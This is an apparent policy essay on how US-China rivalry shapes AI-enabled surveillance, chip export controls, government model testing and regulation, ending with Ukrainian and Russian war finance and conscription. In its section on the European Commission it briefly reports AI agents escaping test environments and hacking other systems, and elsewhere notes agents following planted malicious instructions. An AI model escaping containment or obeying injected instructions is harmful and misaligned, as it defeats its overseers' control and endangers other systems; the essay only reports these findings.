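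Foreign rivalry and fear of unrest are hard to separate as motives for surveillance. An official who thinks foreign agents stir up protests will watch protesters for both reasons. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, applies the same suspicion to families and schools. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that the law forbids parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and that foreigners abroad can be liable under it. They argue that only AI could supply the labor to enforce so broad a law, but their essay is more a forecast than a record of enforcement.

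### Data for military systems

Armies that use AI need data, and Tilly's theory suggests that they might take it from the population as kings once took grain. But much of the data they need is not personal, such as the pictures of warships needed by a system that identifies them.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay explains why AI works better in commerce than in combat. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. When AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable because decisions also require them. Both depend on stable institutions, since people have to record events in the same way and agree on what they want. For example, a ride-hailing company can automate routes and billing because it has standardized maps, records of earlier trips and a simple goal.

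War offers few of these advantages. Wars are rare and differ from one another, the enemy tries to deceive, and even allies disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects military AI to do best in the most bureaucratic work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. An army that wants to use AI has to organize its own records first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed services to make their data available for AI. That exposes soldiers and defense employees, but few other people, to closer monitoring.

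Lindsay thinks AI is better suited to internal security than to war. A government that already censors and watches its people has plenty of data, a steady supply of similar cases, and officials who agree on what they want to prevent. He calls this a "sweet spot" for AI. If he is right, surveillance could grow fastest in authoritarian countries because AI suits the work, whether or not those countries face a foreign rival.

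Part of his argument is out of date. He assumed that only people could supply judgment, and he wrote before today's AI agents, which plan and act as well as predict. But realistic data about a future war remains scarce even with better models.

The largest recent American effort to combine civilian records had little to do with the military. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another and sought access to data from state programs that receive federal money. He said this would reduce waste, fraud and duplication. The following month, the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, and opponents challenged the agreement in court. Tilly described how extraction led rulers into state making. Here the government used its tax records to find people it wanted to deport, but it had collected those records long before the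 rivalry over AI.

China set up a National Data Administration in 2023 to get more economic use out of public and private data. Cowhig describes the government's "AI Plus" initiative, laid out in August 2025, as a plan to spread AI through science, industry, government and daily life. Both could benefit the armed forces, but their main purpose is economic, so they are poor evidence that military demand for data is driving surveillance.

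### Military tools at home

If Coyne and Hall are right, AI developed for foreign wars will reach police and immigration agencies, and in the United States some of it already has. Palantir, a data-analysis company that took early investment from the CIA's venture fund, sold software that American troops used in Afghanistan to find the networks behind roadside bombs. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track whether they leave. In June 2025 the border agency flew Predator drones, a type first used over foreign battlefields, above protests in Los Angeles.

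Surveillance powers have also expanded beyond their original purpose. Agencies built the Section 702 collection to learn about threats abroad. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it extended the collection to immigration control by allowing officials to use the collected messages to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

Most of the money for this work is provided for domestic political reasons. The tax and spending law of July 2025 included about $6.2 billion for border surveillance and screening technology, roughly half of what the Pentagon would receive for AI and joint command and control in 2027 if the $350 billion package failed. Immigration was a central issue in the 2024 election, and an administration with the same aims would probably have bought similar tools without any rivalry with China. Spending on foreign wars had funded much of the tools' development,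 which made them cheaper and easier to buy.

Those wars were also mostly counterinsurgencies. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces had to pick out a few fighters from a large civilian population, which is close to what police do. A war with China over Taiwan would require systems that find ships, aircraft and missiles. If the Pentagon spends its AI budget on those systems, it may produce fewer tools that police want than it did during the earlier wars. Software that combines many sources of data would be an exception, because militaries need it in both kinds of war.

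In China, police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC had supplied it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that the platform links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and checks their behavior for signs of instability. Police sometimes act on its uncertain predictions. The authorities have used this military supplier's system to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities inside China.

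Chinese police also buy directly from civilian companies. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, describes a police unit in Wuxi that worked with eight local AI companies and developed more than 20 kinds of robotic dogs. Ji presents AI policing as a way to fight fraud, direct traffic and maintain social stability. A state magazine has a strong incentive to give the most benign explanation, but it could have cited foreign enemies if officials had wanted to stress them.

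### Cheaper analysis

Until recently, a government could collect far more messages than its staff could read. Suppose an agency holds a million emails. If an analyst needs one minute for each, reading them all takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. At $60 an hour, that costs $1 million. An AI model that processes 500 tokens (pieces of words) per email at $1 per million tokens can read the same emails for $500, slightly more than the cost of one day of an analyst's time ($480). This lets the agency read far more of the email it already holds.

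Automated analysis also weakens legal limits that lawmakers wrote with human searches in mind. Under Section 702, the restrictions apply when an official searches for an American's name, phone number or email address. In *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says that an AI model could analyze the whole database without such a search, and that the government could then argue that the restrictions did not apply. Her warning concerns what the law might permit and is not evidence that agencies have done this.

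American agencies can also buy personal data, such as location histories, from commercial brokers without the warrant they might need to get it from a phone company. The House voted in April 2024 to stop this, but the Senate never took up the bill. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance partly because of such legal gaps. Foreign rivalry has led the government to restrict sales of personal data to its rivals, but not to its own agencies. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have barred American companies from selling sensitive personal data in bulk to buyers linked to China and five other countries.

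ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) reports that China's Communist Party uses large language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it starts. Zhang's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026) describes a Beijing police exhibition in June 2026 where companies offered cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and core motivation. Since July 2025, the government has also offered a national online identity, which lets people log in to websites through a state system.

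*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026) argues that Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. Rinaldi and Mei call AI a workaround for this fragmentation. It may give Beijing better information about local communities without the costly growth in the number of officials that direct rule required in Europe. They warn that AI may also create new vulnerabilities. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) likewise argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

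### Unrest and facial recognition

The best evidence on why Chinese authorities buy surveillance AI suggests that they are responding to unrest at home. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. They searched almost three million government contracts for those that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. They then compared these purchases, made from 2013 to 2019, with 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020.

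An increase of one standard deviation in unrest increased purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the study's summary figures, that means about 18 more incidents led to about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the authorities seem to have reacted to it rather than anticipated it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

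Unrest and purchases might both have risen for another reason, such as rapid local growth, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder affected whether unrest also broke out locally, but they gave the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect of this weather-related unrest was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for local income and government revenue, which bad weather might also affect.

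The technology appears to have helped curb unrest. Weather that favored unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. AI that other public bodies bought made no clear difference. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because the authorities chose where to buy the technology and the main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

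Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked desk jobs. The state gained control while recruiting fewer people, as one would expect if monitoring is becoming cheap.

The study shows that unrest was enough to increase purchases, but it cannot rule out foreign rivalry as a second cause. Its method removes the effect of anything that affected all prefectures in the same quarter, including any national response to the United States. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments, and in Xinjiang the provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the security contracts. The data end before the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and before large language models became widely available.

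National spending is harder to interpret. The researcher Adrian Zenz calculated that China spent about 19 percent more on domestic security in 2017 than its official defense budget, which makes it look a little like the Papal States. But if China understated its defense spending that year by as much as the Pentagon now estimates, it spent more on defense than on domestic security. The domestic security figure also includes spending on ordinary police, courts and prisons.

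### Without the rivalry

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. These included 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets (80 percent) and 35 of the other 126 (28 percent). Military competition may not explain this gap, because countries with large military budgets also tend to be large or rich, and so better able to buy surveillance technology. A fairer test would compare countries of similar wealth that face different threats.

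If the United States and China settled their differences, the search for each other's spies and for smuggled chips would lose much of its purpose. This route to surveillance depends most on foreign rivalry, although Section 702 would still cover terrorists and cartels. Armies would need less data, but their demand for it has so far affected few civilians. Police would keep the military tools they already have, and new ones would probably arrive more slowly. Analysis would keep getting cheaper, because private companies fund most AI development and sell mainly to civilian customers.

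Rivalry may do more to preserve existing surveillance powers than to create new ones. Officials who want Section 702 back cite threats to troops and to the country, and those threats make it harder to insist on a warrant first. Goitein told Ball that if Congress extended the law for six months, surveillance could continue for about 18 months, because the court's certifications last a year.

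## How states are learning to monitor chips, models and AI companies

Tilly's theory predicts that rivalry will give governments more power over AI companies. To have that power, a government would need its own engineers, a legal right to inspect the companies and a record of overruling them. American export controls on chips are a good place to look for all three, because the government adopted them to hold back a military rival.

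### How a chip export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It requires a license to send chips above set limits on computing performance to China or to a company headquartered there, even if the chips are already abroad and belong to a foreign reseller.

Chinese companies could still rent such chips over the internet from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, partly closes this gap. Exporters need a license for chips they know will go to a data center supplying "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data center that starts supplying such companies after it receives the chips also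 needs a license.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. A Chinese customer can therefore rent about 760 H100s before the data center needs a license.

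The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Buyers owned by American companies are exempt.

Chip exporters and data centers must first find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then decides on license applications, and its officers can visit a site abroad to confirm that the equipment is there. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, bureau head Kessler (2026) reported that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas.

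A March 2026 case shows how a buyer might defeat these checks. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer. False documents named that company as the user, while a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The conspirators allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working copies for the manufacturer's audit. They later set out some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

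One defendant has since pleaded guilty, another has pleaded not guilty and a third is a fugitive, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). An updated indictment in December adds a fourth man and alleges that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, helped divert the chips. Megaspeed has called its business lawful.

FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argues that the industry's policing of itself has limits. But if the charges are true, the smugglers expected to fool the government's inspectors in the same way as the company's. More inspections would help little if inspectors can only count boxes and read serial numbers.

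Investigators also rely on companies for leads. In another case, three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million and send them to China through Thailand. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement. The government has had some success of its own, seizing more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in an operation described in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

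BIS therefore relies on the compliance staff of the companies it regulates, much as English kings relied on justices of the peace. This lets a small office oversee an enormous trade, but the staff work for people who profit from sales. Prosecutors say one defendant, a co-founder of the server manufacturer, pressed its compliance team to "speed up their compliance review" of suspicious orders.

### What location tracking would add

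The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to a chip's location, and having the chip respond to a signal.

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in without using GPS. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler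 can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

This works only if each chip has a secret key to prove its identity. Otherwise, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Beijing. The copies in the warehouse could not have responded at all. A smuggler could still disconnect real chips, and the bureau would then know only that they had stopped responding. It would need officers to find out why.

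The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s and complains that the industry wants proof from worldwide use before it will accept any use. The campaigners have the better argument on estimating a chip's location, which needs only ordinary network measurements, but they have shown less about whether the system would withstand a well-funded effort to extract the keys.

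Tracking could also drive customers away. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a statement from China's internet regulator, which had questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Foster had proposed a similar control, and Reuters reported that his original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. If foreign buyers switch to Chinese chips to avoid such controls, the United States will lose the sales and the information that tracking provides.

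Who receives the signals matters as much as the technology. If the chips send them to Nvidia, and Nvidia tells the government only about suspicious cases, the bureau will still depend on the company. The state will have something close to direct rule over the chips if the bureau receives the data itself and has engineers who can interpret it.

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released an annual defense bill that includes chip tracking. The bill, which the House had not yet voted on, would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending (Marketplace,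 *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure from the previous defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Intense rivalry with China already gave Congress a reason to act, but Nvidia was strong enough to block the measure until lawmakers learned of a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

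### The bureau's staff and budget

Export controls add little to state capacity if no one enforces them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that the "extremely constrained resources" of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, make smuggling almost impossible to stop. GAO, the federal audit office, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60 percent of the increase in funding came in 2022 and 2023, when the government was tightening controls on both Russia and China.

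The administration wants much faster growth. Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, gives the bureau's total budget, and Kessler the figures for enforcement.

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

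The request also includes 38 engineers and technical experts. They would assess license applications and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, testify in criminal cases. A regulator needs such experts to question a company's account of its own products.

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security $68 million less than the $303 million requested in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The servers in the March indictment cost $2.5 billion, more than ten times what the bureau spends in a year. Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025) reports that most of the bureau's senior leaders also took forced early retirement in the first two months of the second Trump administration.

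The bureau's penalties have risen much faster than its staff, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A single $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials exceeded its entire 2026 budget. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has therefore argued that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This resembles Tilly's self-reinforcing process, in which an office that collects money helps pay for its own growth. But fines are a poor basis for a permanent budget because they go to the Treasury rather than the bureau, depend on a few very large cases, and should fall if companies start to obey.

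The bureau also has limited control over its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Another rule, which would extend restrictions from blacklisted companies to their affiliates, has been on hold since November 2025, after a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Officials may spend years learning to trace a company's affiliates and then be unable to use that skill because a president has given up the rule in a trade deal.

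A government can even change which chip sales count as smuggling. In December 2025, prosecutors announced that two businessmen were in custody over an alleged scheme to smuggle H100 and H200 chips to China. The announcement came as Trump said he would allow H200 sales there (Axios, *DOJ*, 2025). Faisal reports that the government still considers H200 sales case by case (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

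Export control is the best American evidence for Tilly's prediction. Rivalry has given an existing office more work, more money and more authority over powerful companies. The office remains small, and its authority mostly covers what leaves the country.

### Testing models with the company's permission

Governments know much less about models than about chips, because a developer can keep a model on its own computers and let outsiders see only its answers. In November 2023, Britain created the first government institute to test the most capable models. It grew out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding, and in 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

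Its researchers test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, whether models can act without human control, and how easily a user can get around their safeguards. For the institute's December 2026 report on cyberattacks, OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards off, an option ordinary customers don't have.

But no British law requires a developer to provide this access. A company can withhold a model, delay access until shortly before release, or offer a version that differs from the one it uses internally. The institute has the engineers a regulator needs and can publish an alarming result, but it has no regulatory power to order the company to act on it.

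The American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes voluntary technical standards. The institute could spend up to $10 million in its first year. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks and foreign AI.

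Three months later, the center published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. The center did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the models, so it can examine a rival's open models more freely than American companies' closed ones. Rivalry has affected the center's choice of what to study more than its power to compel companies.

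### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union, by contrast, started with legal power. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can first demand documents, including a developer's own test results. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, through the interface that customers use or through deeper access such as source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access.

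The Commission is only beginning to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has no authority over a model during development, when some of the most dangerous mistakes may happen.

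Staffing also limits the Commission's AI Office. In 2025 it had a little over 125 people for all its work, which includes promoting AI as well as regulating it. The office has not yet overruled a frontier developer.

Europe fits Tilly's theory poorly. The European Commission has the strongest legal right to inspect models, yet it has no army and leads neither side of the AI rivalry. European governments do face a military threat from Russia, but they negotiated the AI Act as a law on product safety and the common market, and they excluded AI used only for military purposes. The United States faces the most intense rivalry but has much weaker powers over its own developers. This comes close to refuting the prediction about regulation, although a successful challenge to the Commission would change the comparison.

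### Fear of falling behind

Rivalry can also lead a government to regulate less. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from them.

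Supporters of a federal override make two main arguments. One is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that a state as large as California can in effect regulate the whole country. The other is that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow its companies down.

The first argument is a reasonable case for a single national law, but not for removing state laws before a national one exists. The race argument depends on how much a law slows companies down. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Complying costs very little compared with what these companies spend on compute. The race argument would be stronger against a law that delayed every new model by a year.

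Overriding state AI laws would centralize authority, but without a federal regulator it would match only part of Tilly's state making. The French crown subdued the lords and also sent royal officials, called intendants, to the provinces. A federal override alone would remove the states' authority without replacing it, leaving the federal government with fewer domestic rivals but less knowledge of its AI companies.

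The same fear, in this case that restrictions would push other countries toward Chinese technology, has weakened export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

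American officials who want to keep chips from China have reason to build an inspectorate, but those who want American developers to stay ahead have reason not to regulate them. So far, rivalry with China has increased the government's control over exports more than its control over what developers do at home.

### The proposals of late 2026

Some developers now want a stronger regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

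Placing evaluators inside AI laboratories and giving officials the power to stop training runs would give the US government nearly everything its testing center lacks. The evaluators could see unreleased models, and officials could act on what the evaluators found. Officials would need considerable expertise to use this power well, since stopping the wrong run could waste enormous sums of private money.

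David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a large company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. This is plausible, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a small rival cannot. But limiting the rules to the few companies that train the most capable models would address much of the objection. An earlier Anthropic draft provides a better reason for caution.

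In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would hold much of the evidence, and officials might struggle to prove such a risk was imminent before anyone had used the model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

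The main difference between the two texts is that the leaked bill would require officials to prove extreme danger before they could stop a company, while Amodei's later plan would require the company to accept testing and inspectors before anyone had proved danger. Michael Mann's observation that capitalist democracies are weak against their most powerful groups applies here, because a company that expects regulation has good reason to write the first draft of the rules.

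On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The British institute will therefore continue to depend on companies' consent, even as the government asks other countries to accept independent checks.

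### How an agreement would build the same offices

Tilly thought that both war and peacemaking shaped states. In his 1985 essay, he argued that coalitions of states that made peace mattered even more than those that made war. From 1648 at the latest, European powers met at the end of major wars to settle the borders, and sometimes the rulers, of the countries that had fought. States developed partly in response to what other states would recognize and permit.

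An agreement to limit AI could shape governments too, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a precedent. Each member must set up a national authority, and chemical plants that work with certain substances must declare what they make and admit international inspectors. In the United States, BIS, which now also restricts chip exports to a rival, collects these declarations from private companies and accompanies the inspectors on their visits.

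Suppose the United States and China agreed that no one would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of that size would take 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29 days on 100,000 chips, but more than ten years on 760, the number a Chinese company can rent under the November rule. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest data centers, at least until developers found ways to spread training across many small ones or to get the same abilities from less computation.

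By Tilly's second rule, this kind of regulation should cost relatively little to enforce, since a few officers can watch a resource that passes through a few places. Location tracking would help them notice chips moving to an undeclared site. Engineers who now investigate smuggling could check how many chips a data center held and how much computing those chips had done.

However, officials learn mainly about chips that go abroad when they enforce export controls. A mutual limit would require each government to count the chips on its own territory and open its companies to inspection. American officials would need a legal right to enter private data centers at home, and developers would resist if foreign inspectors might learn how they train their models. China would have to declare the chips that Huawei makes, which American export records do not cover.

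Neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything like this. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they wanted "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A reporting channel needs only a few officials who can reach each other quickly, while checking a limit on training would require hundreds who know what is inside a data center.

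## Ukraine and Russia: states using AI in a long war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine and Russia have both had to find money and soldiers for a long war, and both have adopted military AI while fighting it. They are the closest available test of Tilly's theory, because the United States and China are rivals at peace and can put off the taxes and domestic fights that the theory predicts. The test is imperfect because the war began on a smaller scale in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and several of the relevant changes began before 2022.

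### Who pays for the war

The main figures in Ukraine's draft budget for 2027 come from h.ua's *Уряд схвалив проєкт держбюджету-2027* (2026), and the deficit figure comes from УНН's *Бюджетная пропасть в 2027 году*. For Russia, Kolyandr's *Russia's 2027 Budget* (2026) gives the draft totals. ABC News' *Russia backs tax rises as 2027 budget sees military spending soar* (2026) gives the defense budget that the lower house of parliament approved on November 24.

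| Plans for 2027 | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 7.27 trillion hryvnias (about $163 billion) | 48.8 trillion rubles (about $594 billion) |
| Revenue as a share of spending | 78% | 89% |
| Defense as a share of spending | 67% | 35% |
| Defense as a share of GDP | 44% | About 7% |
| Deficit as a share of GDP | 15% | 2.2% |
| Money needed from abroad, as a share of spending | About 32% | Sanctions bar most foreign borrowing |

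The Ukrainian defense figure includes internal security and the Russian one does not, but that cannot explain most of the gap.

Ukraine cut taxes at the start of the full-scale war. In March 2022 it let many businesses replace value-added tax (VAT) and profit tax with a 2 percent tax on turnover, to help them survive. It ended this concession in August 2023, and in December 2024 it raised its military levy on most personal income from 1.5 to 5 percent. Parliament had introduced the levy as a temporary measure in 2014, during the first phase of the war.

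Taxes still fall far short of what Ukraine spends. The government needs $52.6 billion from abroad in 2027. By November 2026, it had received about $30 billion in budget support but had secured less than half of the 2027 amount, according to Радіо Свобода's *Понад половина потреб України в зовнішньому фінансуванні на 2027 рік не забезпечена*. A revised budget later that month showed €70 billion in uncovered needs, apparently using a broader definition (УНН's *Ухудшение прогноза роста ВВП и 70 млрд евро непокрытых потребностей*).

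Much of this money will never come out of Ukrainian taxes. The G7 countries lent $50 billion against the profits on frozen Russian assets, and in December 2025 the European Union agreed to lend €90 billion that Ukraine must repay only if Russia pays reparations. Queralt's work on foreign loans suggests that a war financed this way builds less fiscal capacity. But for most of the war, donors did not let Ukraine spend budget support on weapons or soldiers' pay, so domestic taxes had to cover those. Foreign lenders also set conditions, and according to h.ua, $29.5 billion of the 2027 money depends on parliament passing related bills. If those laws improve tax collection, outside money could help build fiscal capacity instead of replacing it.

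Russia started with more money of its own. Oil and gas supplied about 42 percent of federal revenue in 2022 but about 23 percent in 2025, as oil income fell and other revenue grew. The liquid part of the National Welfare Fund, where Russia saves oil income, shrank from 9.7 trillion rubles at the time of the invasion to about 4 trillion.

With less income from oil and no access to foreign bond markets, the government turned to its own population for money. It raised the corporate profit tax from 20 to 25 percent in 2025 and VAT from 20 to 22 percent in 2026. It also extended VAT to many more small businesses in 2026. For 2027, the lower house voted to tax interest, dividends and property sales at 13 to 22 percent, up from 13 to 15 percent. The change affects about 4 million people and exempts soldiers, according to The Moscow Times' *Finance Ministry Unveils 2027 Budget Draft With Fresh Tax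 Hikes* (2026). Kolyandr expects the increase to raise 500 to 700 billion rubles a year, only 3 to 4 percent of the defense budget. Mining companies will also pay a windfall tax.

Even so, Russia has missed every deficit target since the invasion. The 2025 budget planned for a deficit of 0.5 percent of GDP, but the actual deficit was 2.6 percent. Russia covers the gap mostly by borrowing at home.

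Russia is therefore closer than Ukraine to Tilly's path from war to extraction. But its tax collectors rely on systems that predate the invasion. Mikhail Mishustin, now prime minister, ran the tax service from 2010 to 2020, and from 2015 its computers matched the VAT invoices of buyers and sellers. The war gave the government a reason to use these systems more fully.

AI accounts for little of the pressure on Ukraine's or Russia's budget. About 84 percent of Ukraine's planned defense spending would go to soldiers' pay and to weapons and equipment of all kinds.

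### Finding the soldiers

*Apps at War* (Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, 2026) reports that volunteers filled Ukraine's army at first, but fewer came forward during 2023. The state then had to find men who had not volunteered, using Soviet-style paper files kept by local recruitment offices. Many of these offices were corrupt, and in August 2023 President Zelensky dismissed all their regional heads.

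A law that took effect on May 18, 2024 required every man aged 18 to 60 to update his records within sixty days (hi-tech.ua's *The Ministry of Defense of Ukraine launched the Reserve+ application*). The defense ministry released Reserve+, a phone app for doing this, the same day. By June more than a million people had used it, while only 21,735 had gone to a recruitment center, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry*. A deputy minister said the centers would have needed about a year to process a million requests.

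Ukraine could build Reserve+ quickly because it had already moved much of its civilian administration online. It set up a Ministry of Digital Transformation in 2019 and launched Diia, an app for public services, in 2020. Diia now serves more than 20 million people and draws on registers that ministries share. A 2017 law had also created Oberih, the national register of people liable for military service. The full-scale war led officials to complete that register and connect it to people's phones.

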